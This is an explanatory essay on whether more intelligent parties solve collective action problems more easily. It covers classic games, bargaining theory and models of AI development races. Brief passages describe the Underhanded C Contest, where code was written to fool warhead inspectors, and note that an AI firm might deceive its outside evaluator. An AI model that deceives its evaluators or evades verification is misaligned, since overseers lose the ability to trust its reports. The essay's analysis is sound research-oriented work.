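# Do collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as participants become more intelligent?

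## The question and the games behind it

A collective action problem arises when each party does what is best for itself, but the result is worse for all of them than another outcome they could have reached. For example, fishers overfish the waters they all depend on, and rival states arm against each other and end up poorer and no safer. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the economist's explanation that one party gets the benefit of an action while the group bears at least some of the harm, so each party does more of it than is best for the group. Most of the tools for analysing these problems come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

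The parties to these failures can be clever enough to notice an outcome they would all prefer and still be unable to reach it. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the AI Safety Book textbook, begins with the observation that intelligent agents can act rationally, each in its own interest, and still produce results that none of them wants. The spread of farming may be an old example. Early farmers, Assadi notes, were more malnourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming got more food out of the same land, and the larger populations tended to win the fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Nobody had to reason badly for this to happen, and unusually clever foragers with farmers for neighbours would have faced the same choice.

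### Three games with the same four payoffs

Three small games cover most of the ground. Each has two parties with two moves, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in all of them; only their order changes. A's payoff comes first in each cell. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the numbers fall like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

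If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and B should do the same for the same reason. Each then gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to early 1950, when the researchers Flood and Dresher persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists.

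Flood and Dresher wanted to know whether players would reach what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could have gained by changing only their own move. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, but it is also inefficient, meaning that another available outcome is better for every player. It can be both because no player gains by switching to cooperation alone, even though all of them would gain by switching together.

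A more intelligent player of this game decides faster but still defects. Clifton mentions an exception in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all the work that people do). A player that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar opponent will choose, so it cooperates if the two are alike enough, whereas a player that follows the more common causal decision theory still defects.

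Arms races often look like a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reprints the reasoning. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned that both sides might refrain. Jervis thinks this omission strongly biased the analysis, and a more intelligent staff officer would presumably have noticed it. But if the payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the advice would have been the same, because Britain could not ensure by itself that neither side built.

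Swapping the 5 and the 3 turns the game into the Stag Hunt, which goes back to Rousseau. The hunters catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the stag escapes.

| | B stays at post | B chases rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at post | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A chases rabbit | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here both hunters most want the same outcome, and there are two equilibria, one good and one bad. Which one they reach depends on how confident each is that the other will stay put. With these numbers, A should stay if A thinks the probability that B will stay is above one third. Jervis points out that a hunter who will starve without a meal today may desert even if he trusts his companions. Changing the 0 to −10 to represent starvation raises the required probability from one third to about 85 per cent.

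Jervis gives several reasons why one hunter might doubt another. The other hunter might not understand the situation, might lack the self-control to ignore a passing rabbit, or might worry that a third hunter is unreliable. More intelligence helps with understanding and perhaps with self-control. It does less to remove the worry about a third hunter, because that worry can be reasonable and saying it aloud makes everyone else more nervous.

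An arms race resembles the Stag Hunt when both states would like mutual disarmament best and arm only out of fear. The "security dilemma", as scholars of international relations call it, feeds this fear. Jervis explains that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, Britain needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but any navy that size also threatened every country with a coast, colonies or trade.

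If we instead swap the 1 and the 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, we get Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which the players choose definite moves. In each, one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and neither outcome is wasteful, because no other outcome is better for both. Only the crash is wasteful, and it happens when both drivers misjudge each other. If each thinks the other will swerve with a probability above one third, each does best by not swerving, and they collide. An arms race partly resembles Chicken when each side hopes that a show of determination will make the other drop out. But Chicken is a poor model of a long build-up, because it makes mutual defiance the worst result for both, and rivals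 have kept arming against each other for decades. It better fits the crisis at the end of a race.

### What "more intelligent" could mean

Intelligence includes at least three skills that matter in these games. The first is foresight, the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions. Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have stayed out of the First World War if they had foreseen how total it would be, instead of expecting a limited war like the Franco-Prussian War. The second is accuracy about what other parties want, what they know and what they will do next. The third is strategic invention, the ability to find moves that nobody had considered.

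Inventive participants can change the game itself. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed boat drew a spot by lot and moved one place along every day, so that over a year everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. People can also use the same inventiveness to cheat on such a scheme or to devise new kinds of threat.

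None of these skills includes the ability to bind oneself to a commitment, or to show others that one is bound. Two shopkeepers of modest intelligence can sign a contract that a court will enforce, but two heads of state have no such court, however intelligent they are. It is an open question whether more intelligent machines would gain this ability. Assadi doubts that they necessarily would. He writes that if future AI systems resemble much larger versions of today's, their code may be hardly more transparent to them, or easier for them to modify at will, than human brains are to us.

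It also matters who gets smarter. In the Stag Hunt a gifted hunter gains little from seeing the advantage of the stag if a slower companion does not see it, so the slowest member of the party can hold back the rest. Chicken works almost the other way round. If A can predict B's move perfectly and B cannot predict A's, there is never a crash: A swerves when B is going to dare and dares when B is going to swerve. Give both drivers the same gift and each must predict a prediction of itself, and nothing in the game settles where that ends. (It can even pay to be the predictable one. A driver who is certain to go straight, and whose opponent can tell, wins.)

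### The bargaining range

Real disputes usually allow more than two moves, and the parties can talk. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, worked out why this makes war so puzzling. Suppose A and B quarrel over a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B wins all of it with probability 0.4, and the war costs each of them 10. On average, then, war is worth

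- to A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50
- to B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30

A prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. These divisions make up the bargaining range. In Fearon's general version, where the prize is worth 1, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs.

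War may be "worth it" for both sides, in that each expects to end up with more than nothing. Fearon objects that many explanations of war go no further and leave out the comparison that matters, between war and a settlement. Fighting reduces a prize of 100 to 80, and the 20 lost equals the width of the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war.

Under this formula, intelligence might change the range in two ways. If A's generals become better strategists and raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8, the range moves to 70–90 but stays just as wide, so A gets more and peace is as available as before. If both sides instead find ways to fight with smaller losses, of only 2 each, the range shrinks to 58–62. A deal is still possible, but a smaller error is enough to miss it.

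The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties disagree about it, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that both mind what they lose by fighting. Preferences can weaken this last condition however intelligent the parties are. Clifton notes that harming the other side partly compensates a spiteful party for its own losses.

Fearon also assumed that the prize could be divided, but a throne or a holy site cannot be. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a bargaining range exists even over an indivisible prize, because the two sides could draw lots for it. If A had a 0.6 chance of winning the draw, A could expect 60 and B 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. The obstacle, he argues, is that the sides cannot credibly promise to accept a loss. If B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while a war would still be worth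 30 to it, so B would fight.

### Why rational parties still fail

Fearon gives private information and commitment problems as the two main reasons rational parties may fail to reach a deal, even if a range of acceptable deals always exists. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength, costs or resolve that the other does not. Each side has reason to bluff about it, so a party may risk a demand that the other rejects. In a commitment problem, both sides would take the deal if they could trust it, but one will later have an incentive to break it and cannot assure the other that it won't. For instance, a state that expects to grow much stronger may be unable to credibly promise not to use that strength.

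Clifton adds a third cause, miscoordination. Fearon assumes that the parties will find an efficient equilibrium if one is available, and Clifton drops that assumption. In the example above, with no secrets and perfect enforcement, A might bind itself to accept nothing below 65 at the same moment that B binds itself to accept nothing below 45. Each demand on its own lies inside the bargaining range, but together they come to 110, which is more than the whole prize. The parties then fight, even though both knew how to share it.

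Clifton believes the list is complete apart from a few cases he considers implausible. In one of those, parties settle into a bad equilibrium when a good one exists, as when both hunters chase rabbits. Dismissing this case seems a little hasty, since Jervis sees it as close to the central problem of international politics. It can also happen without any error, because each hunter correctly expects the other to leave. The causes on the list don't always lead to a fight, either. *War Is in the Error Term*, a paper that takes up Fearon's argument, treats his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Greater intelligence could therefore make fights rarer without ruling them out.

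Intelligence by itself should remove plain error, which is not on the list because the list assumes rational parties. Fearon gives the example of military analysts who have the same facts but reach different conclusions because the problem is too complex for them. Fully rational analysts would agree. Assadi cautiously expects bargaining to become more rational in this way, because bargaining skill is useful and leaders might hand parts of a negotiation to AI assistants.

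Private information is the only one of the three causes that intelligence alone could plausibly remove, and only in some disputes. An acute observer can infer much from what a rival builds, buys and backs away from. But Fearon insists that ignorance is never the whole cause, because something must also be stopping the parties from telling each other the truth. A more intelligent party is also better at hiding that truth. When the evidence is hard to fake, the observer should be able to learn the truth anyway. In other cases the outcome is unclear, and Assadi thinks we shouldn't be very confident either way.

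Commitment problems, unlike problems of uncertainty, can persist even with perfect knowledge. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which went to war after learning that Hitler was an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. If uncertainty had been the problem, war should have become less likely as the British learned more about him. Foresight can make commitment problems worse, because a party that looks further ahead will see more occasions when the other side would want to break its word. A clever party might invent a device that makes promises binding, but the device, rather than intelligence itself, would then solve the problem, and both sides would have to be able to build and trust it.

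Better prediction should reduce miscoordination, up to a point. Two parties who understood each other well would seldom make demands as far apart as 65 and 45. Clifton thinks some risk remains however good they become at disclosure and commitment, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what the other has done. A's best demand depends on B's, which B is choosing by trying to predict A's.

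## What better information does to bargaining and to arms races

More intelligent participants would presumably know more about each other. In a dispute that might lead to war, full knowledge removes one reason to fight, though partial knowledge can create another. In a race to build a dangerous technology, even full knowledge can make every party less safe.

### War through private information

In the earlier example, A would win a prize worth 100 in a war with probability 0.6, at a cost of 10 to each side. Suppose A no longer knows whether war would cost B 10 or 30, and puts the probability of 30 at q. B would win 40 on average, so war is worth 30 to B if it costs B 10, and only 10 if it costs B 30. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

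Only two demands make sense for A. If A demands 70, B keeps 30 and accepts whatever its costs are. If A demands 90, B keeps 10, which is enough for a high-cost B but not for a low-cost one. A low-cost B fights, and the war is worth 50 to A. On average, then, A gets

- from demanding 70: 70
- from demanding 90: 90q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 40q

The larger demand gives A a higher expected payoff when q is above one half, and war then follows with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.6, for example, A expects 74 from demanding 90, and the chance of war is 40 per cent. The gamble is A's best choice even though A knows that war would waste 20.

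If A knew B's costs, it would demand 70 from a low-cost B and 90 from a high-cost B, and both would accept. There would be no war, and A's average would rise from 74 to 82 when q is 0.6. B would gain nothing, since a low-cost B ends up with 30 either way and a high-cost B with 10.

Imperfect information can instead make war more likely. Suppose q is 0.4, so that without further information A demands 70 and always gets peace. A then hires a spy who is right about B's costs four times out of five. When the spy reports high costs, the probability that they really are high rises from 40 to 73 per cent, so A demands 90. In 12 per cent of cases (0.6 × 0.2), B's costs are low but the spy reports high ones, and war follows. If q had been 0.6, the same spy would have cut the risk of war from 40 per cent to 8. A would hire the spy in both cases, because A's average goes up by 4 in each. Clifton makes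 the related point that perfect disclosure by AI systems might end this kind of conflict, but a small improvement in their ability to disclose could make it worse.

### Why parties hide what would help them agree

B can't convince A that its costs are low just by saying so. A high-cost B would make the same claim, because if A believed it, A would demand 70 instead of 90 and B would keep 30 instead of 10. A can work this out, so it will ignore the claim. Making B more intelligent wouldn't make the claim more credible, because a high-cost B would be equally intelligent and could argue just as persuasively.

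Proof is different from talk because withholding it can also reveal information. Suppose B can open its accounts to inspectors or keep them shut, but can't forge them, and that its costs are equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30. Suppose also that the two sides split the saving from peace evenly, according to A's best estimate of B's costs. B then gets 40 if A estimates 10, 35 if A estimates 20 and 30 if A estimates 30. If B keeps its accounts shut, A at first assumes average costs of 20 and gives it 35. B therefore does better by opening them if its costs are 10. Once A expects this, it takes shut accounts to mean costs of 20 or 30 and gives B only 32.5. B then does better by opening its accounts if its costs are 20, too. In the end B keeps them shut only if its costs are 30, so A learns B's costs either way. Economists call this unravelling, and Clifton credits it to papers that Grossman and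 Milgrom published separately in 1981.

Intelligence helps here, because A has to draw the right conclusion from silence. If A kept treating silent opponents as average, the weak ones could stay hidden. But unravelling also requires that B has proof of how tough it is, that A knows B has it, and that showing it doesn't hurt B, and intelligence doesn't supply these conditions. If A thinks some tough opponents can't prove their toughness, weak opponents can hide among them.

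When people can't prove what they privately know, sometimes no negotiation, however cleverly designed, can get around the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed this in 1983 for a seller and a buyer who each know privately what an object is worth to them, when either might value it more. If both take part voluntarily and act in their own interest, and no outsider subsidises the deal, no procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating it, and paying them enough to be honest would cost more than the value the sale creates. If the two values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's.

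The theorem doesn't cover the dispute between A and B, where a division of 65 to 35 would suit A and every kind of B better than war. War happens there only because A can issue an ultimatum and expects to gain by risking war. A similar difficulty arises when the secrets are large compared with the costs of war. If A might privately expect 60 from fighting and B might privately expect 45, no division of 100 is certain to satisfy both. In line with this, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a result by Fey and Ramsay that a bargaining game has a completely peaceful equilibrium only if the joint cost of war is large enough.

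### Transparency against deception

The most useful proof is often the most dangerous to give. In Assadi's example, the United States might find it hard to prove that it could strike back after a nuclear attack without revealing something that helps an enemy destroy that ability. A leader's resolve is also hard to prove, because no reliable lie detector exists.

Technology might eventually help with both. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Clifton describes a bargain that would have much the same effect. Once A has committed not to exploit B's secret weapon, B reveals the weapon and its own strength, and the two settle the dispute by a lottery weighted by strength. Clifton cites a 2022 result of his with DiGiovanni that an efficient equilibrium always exists for parties able to do this.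 But this replaces the information problem with a commitment problem, because A's promise has to bind before A learns the secret. Clifton also suspects that some very complex parties could never disclose enough. If a rival can learn how willing a civilisation is to fight only by running a simulation that needs vast computing power, it may be unable to run the simulation or check the result.

Assadi expects people to invest in transparency, since they already work to keep a good reputation. But deception may improve as well, and he gives an example from nuclear arms control. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write malicious code that looks harmless to an expert reader. In 2015 the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative set a problem about disarmament. In it, two states have agreed to let inspectors measure each warhead before it is dismantled. To protect military secrets,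 a program compares the measurement with that of a genuine warhead and reports only "yes" or "no". Contestants had to write a version that would pass every test but later answer "yes" to objects that weren't warheads, so that a state could take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed, which allowed an object with very little fissile material to pass.

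The trick is a problem for the optimist because a yes-or-no program of this kind is what lets a state prove one fact while hiding others, and that secrecy also gives a cheat an opportunity to deceive. But the contest rewarded only deception, so it doesn't show how often a well-funded inspector would have caught the trick. Assadi reports Heim's remark that the winning trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The parties could still misunderstand the specification they had agreed on, and a cheat could exploit that.

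### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

In war, private information is a problem because it leads each side to misjudge what the other will accept. In a race to build a new technology, nobody has to accept anything, but each side can use knowledge of its rival to judge how much it can gain by taking risks.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e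 is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping every precaution. In the following example, two teams have µ at 2 and enmity at 1, and only what they know varies.

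**Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** Both choose the same safety level s, and each wins half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, which is ε/2. Winning instead of losing is worth s to the team, so it gains sε/2. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/2. Since s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

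**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability x now expects an x/2 chance of winning. A weak team would seldom win by playing safe, so it has little to lose by taking risks. In equilibrium, a team chooses safety of x/(1 + e), which is x/2 here. A team with capability 0.5 takes a quarter of the possible precautions, while one with capability 2 takes them all. The stronger team still wins, but it may not be very strong. The risk of disaster, averaged over all possible winners, is one third.

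**Each team knows both capabilities.** Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.3. At enmity 1 the other team gets nothing from losing, so it will do this whenever s − 0.3 is above zero. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1 the average risk across all races is 42 per cent, even though a quarter of them have a lead above 1 and are perfectly safe.

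The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for the average race, where a small cut probably won't change the winner. A team that learns the race is close can see that a small cut will decide it. Learning that the race isn't close can make a team more careful, but in most rows the teams that knew nothing were already as careful as possible.

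Learning the rival's capability as well as one's own can raise or lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, disaster comes mainly from weak winners, and a weak winner means that both teams were weak. That quickly becomes rare as skill matters more, so doubling µ from 2 to 4 divides the risk by four. When both capabilities are public, disaster comes from close races, which become rare more slowly, and the same doubling cuts the risk by slightly less than half. In the last row, public information lowers the risk. Skill matters less there, so when teams know only their own capability, most winners are too weak to be careful. Enmity is also milder, so when both capabilities are public, a lead of only half a point is enough for complete safety.

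If greater intelligence raised every team's capability by the same amount, none of the figures in this model would change, because only the differences between teams count. Teams that know more about themselves leave the safest column, and espionage then moves them from the fourth column to the fifth. Greater intelligence would lower the risk if it raised µ by making skill count for more relative to recklessness. Whether it would do so presumably depends on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ except steer research towards approaches where cutting corners brings little advantage.

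### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

The model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues put it in. They keep the rest of the model for two states developing a dangerous military technology, but let state i win with probability

exp(m·k<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(m·k<sub>i</sub>) + exp(m·k<sub>j</sub>)),

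where k is a state's capability minus its safety and m is the decisiveness of the race. If a state is 0.2 ahead, it wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the formula turns into the rule used by Armstrong and colleagues.

The race is still at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability as when they do. But whether private or public information is more dangerous now depends on m. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves the odds less, so even close rivals have less reason to do it. A state that can see it is far behind also has little reason to take risks, whereas one that only suspects it is weak may take them needlessly.

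Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles as an example of needless risk. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest and credible disclosure might have prevented the race. That may be right about the start of the build-up, but it doesn't explain the rest well, because the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

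Their account of the atomic bomb has a similar gap. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and physicists still published important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the race became more decisive, secrecy increased, and the Americans pressed ahead despite Edward Teller's fear that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, so better information might have kept him out of the race. But the same paper cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

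The idea that a state far behind will relax also depends on the state making only one decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time. In it, a laggard waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports a preregistered experiment in which players of a repeated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. Each risk in that game fell on the player who took it, not on everyone, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about shared disasters.

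Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run dangerous tests during the race, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so each is less cautious. The risk of disaster rises at all three levels of information.

### What an agreement changes

All the figures so far assume that the teams can't make a deal. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If they race, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 and the other team half of that, 0.2. If a court could enforce a deal in which both teams take every precaution, the leader would still win, because both would slow down equally, but there would be no disaster. The leader would get 1 and the other team 0.5, so both would sign the deal.

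In the Armstrong model, the more capable team wins at every level of enmity as long as teams know at least their own capability. Cutting corners therefore adds danger without changing who wins. An enforceable agreement on complete safety would reduce every figure in the table to zero, including those for fully informed teams. Knowledge is dangerous in the model because the teams have no such agreement. Only a trailing team with maximum enmity would gain nothing by signing, because it gets zero whether a rival succeeds or a disaster occurs.

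Enforcing such an agreement requires a different kind of knowledge, because the court needs to know how careful each team is being but not how capable it is. In practice, inspectors who can check a laboratory's precautions will usually learn a good deal about its progress too. If the agreement later broke down, the teams would be racing again and would know how close the race was. But keeping capabilities secret can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote.

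Luck also makes a deal harder. A laggard that might win by being reckless gives up that chance when it agrees to be careful, so it may want something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, examines a trade in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power if they don't build weapons. They find that such a pact can sometimes enforce itself. Knowing that a race is dangerous can also make firms more willing to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* adds to the Armstrong model an agreement under which AI firms would give away part of any enormous profits. In the model, firms accepted worse terms when there were more competitors, skill mattered less or enmity was higher, all of which make the race more dangerous.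 Information that makes a race more dangerous may therefore also strengthen the case for ending it.

If no court exists, rivals may still restrain each other by watching and reacting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm's top speed of 1. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three cases:

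- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slow pace, because the danger is too small to outweigh the profits from racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to the safe pace is an equilibrium, and a firm whose rival always races would still gain by slowing down for a while.

In the middle range, each firm holds back because its rival would otherwise start racing. Secrecy weakens that threat. Suppose firms can see each other's models only on release, six months after they are built, and a firm that holds back advances at half of top speed. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival notices, and the rival never catches up. With α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and a discount rate of 3, the middle range covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1. At a disaster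 rate of 0.9, firms can sustain restraint with a delay of up to about 0.6 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed needs to gain one unit of capability. At 0.7, the limit is only about 0.2. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay is, so openness doesn't guarantee restraint.

This reverses the lesson of the earlier models. Seeing a rival's capability is dangerous when the parties choose only once, but useful when they can respond to each other and both would like to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh begin with a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay before rivals learn of its progress.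 Their model leaves out several things that would matter in practice, such as races among more than two firms and the possibility that a firm might deceive its evaluator.

Knowing how far a rival has got may not be enough to prevent a ruinous race if a firm doubts that the rival will act rationally. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. When the firms doubt each other's rationality, a ruinous race may occur in every equilibrium. Becoming more intelligent could therefore help the firms in such a race, provided that each could see that the other had also become more intelligent.

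## Reasoning further ahead: repeated games and experiments with people

A small doubt about a rival's rationality can also make cooperation possible when two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times. If they are completely certain that both reason perfectly, neither will cooperate.

### When both players know the last round

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in each round. Both know the number of rounds, and no court can enforce a promise. In round 100 there are no later rounds to consider, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round 99 both can see that nothing they do will change round 100, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. Each player ends up with 100 points, when cooperating throughout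 would have given each of them 300.

Players who reason less thoroughly can do better. A pair who cooperated out of habit and noticed the argument only when ten rounds remained would get 280 each. Expert players don't always follow the argument. In Flood and Dresher's original game of 1950, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams both cooperated in 60 of the 100 rounds.

Backward induction requires both players to be rational, each to be sure that the other is rational, each to be sure that the other is sure, and so on through about as many layers as there are rounds. The economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 how much its conclusion depends on this certainty. Suppose B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A will cooperate until B defects and then defect for good, and a 99 per cent chance that A will defect from the start. B can defect throughout,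 or cooperate in the first round and see what A does.

- If A is stubborn, B can cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for 302 points. Defecting from the start would get only 104, so cooperating gains 198.
- If A isn't stubborn, B gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round and then defects too, so cooperating loses 1.

A 1 per cent chance of gaining 198 is worth more than a 99 per cent chance of losing 1, so B cooperates. If A is rational, A can work this out, and so has good reason to act like the stubborn type until near the end. Kreps and colleagues proved a stronger result for games with a small chance that a player follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit however long the game is, so in a long enough game the players cooperate almost all the time.

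In 1985 the mathematician Abraham Neyman showed that limiting the players' memory can also sustain cooperation. He treated each player as a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. A machine needs only two states to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. But to cooperate 99 times and defect in round 100, it has to count the rounds, which takes 100 states. A machine with 99 states can at best start defecting in round 99. It then gets 5 and 1 points in the last two rounds, the same total of 6 it would have got by cooperating in both. Since defecting gains it nothing, two such machines can cooperate to the end. Neyman also showed that machines with far more states than the game has rounds can still cooperate almost fully, provided the game is long enough.

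So greater intelligence destroys cooperation in these games only when players have more memory than they need and no doubt about each other. Being able to foresee the end isn't enough. Doubt helps preserve cooperation here but undermined it in *Racing to Ruin*, perhaps because a firm in that race couldn't start again once it had stopped, whereas a player who tries cooperating in a repeated dilemma risks only one bad round.

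### When nobody knows the last round

Fishers who share a bay, or states that share a border, rarely know which of their dealings will be the last. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Suppose also that each player threatens permanent punishment: if the other ever defects, the player will defect in every later round. The expected payoffs are then

- from cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
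- from defecting: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Patience has the same effect as the chance of another round. A player who cares half as much about the next round as about this one faces the same choice as a patient player who expects a 50% chance that the game will end after each round.

Foresight makes cooperation easier to sustain here. A player who looks only one round ahead compares a gain of 2 now with a loss of 2 in the next round, and so cooperates only if the next round is certain. For a player who looks two rounds ahead, the required probability of another round falls to about 0.62. It falls to 0.54 for three rounds and 0.5 for a player who considers the whole future. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few rounds of foresight, and looking thirty rounds ahead instead of three adds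 little.

Clever players who can talk may undermine the threat of permanent punishment. Both lose 2 points a round while it lasts, so after a defection they would both gain by agreeing to start again. If they expect to do this, the punishment no longer deters anyone. Farrell and Maskin (1989) analysed a remedy in which the offender makes amends by cooperating for a while as the victim defects. The victim gets 5 points in each of these rounds, so has no reason to skip them. With one round of amends, an offender gains 2 by cheating and then loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation needs a δ of at least two thirds. Intelligent players can thus find the weakness in permanent punishment and also design a sturdier arrangement, though this one works only if they are more patient.

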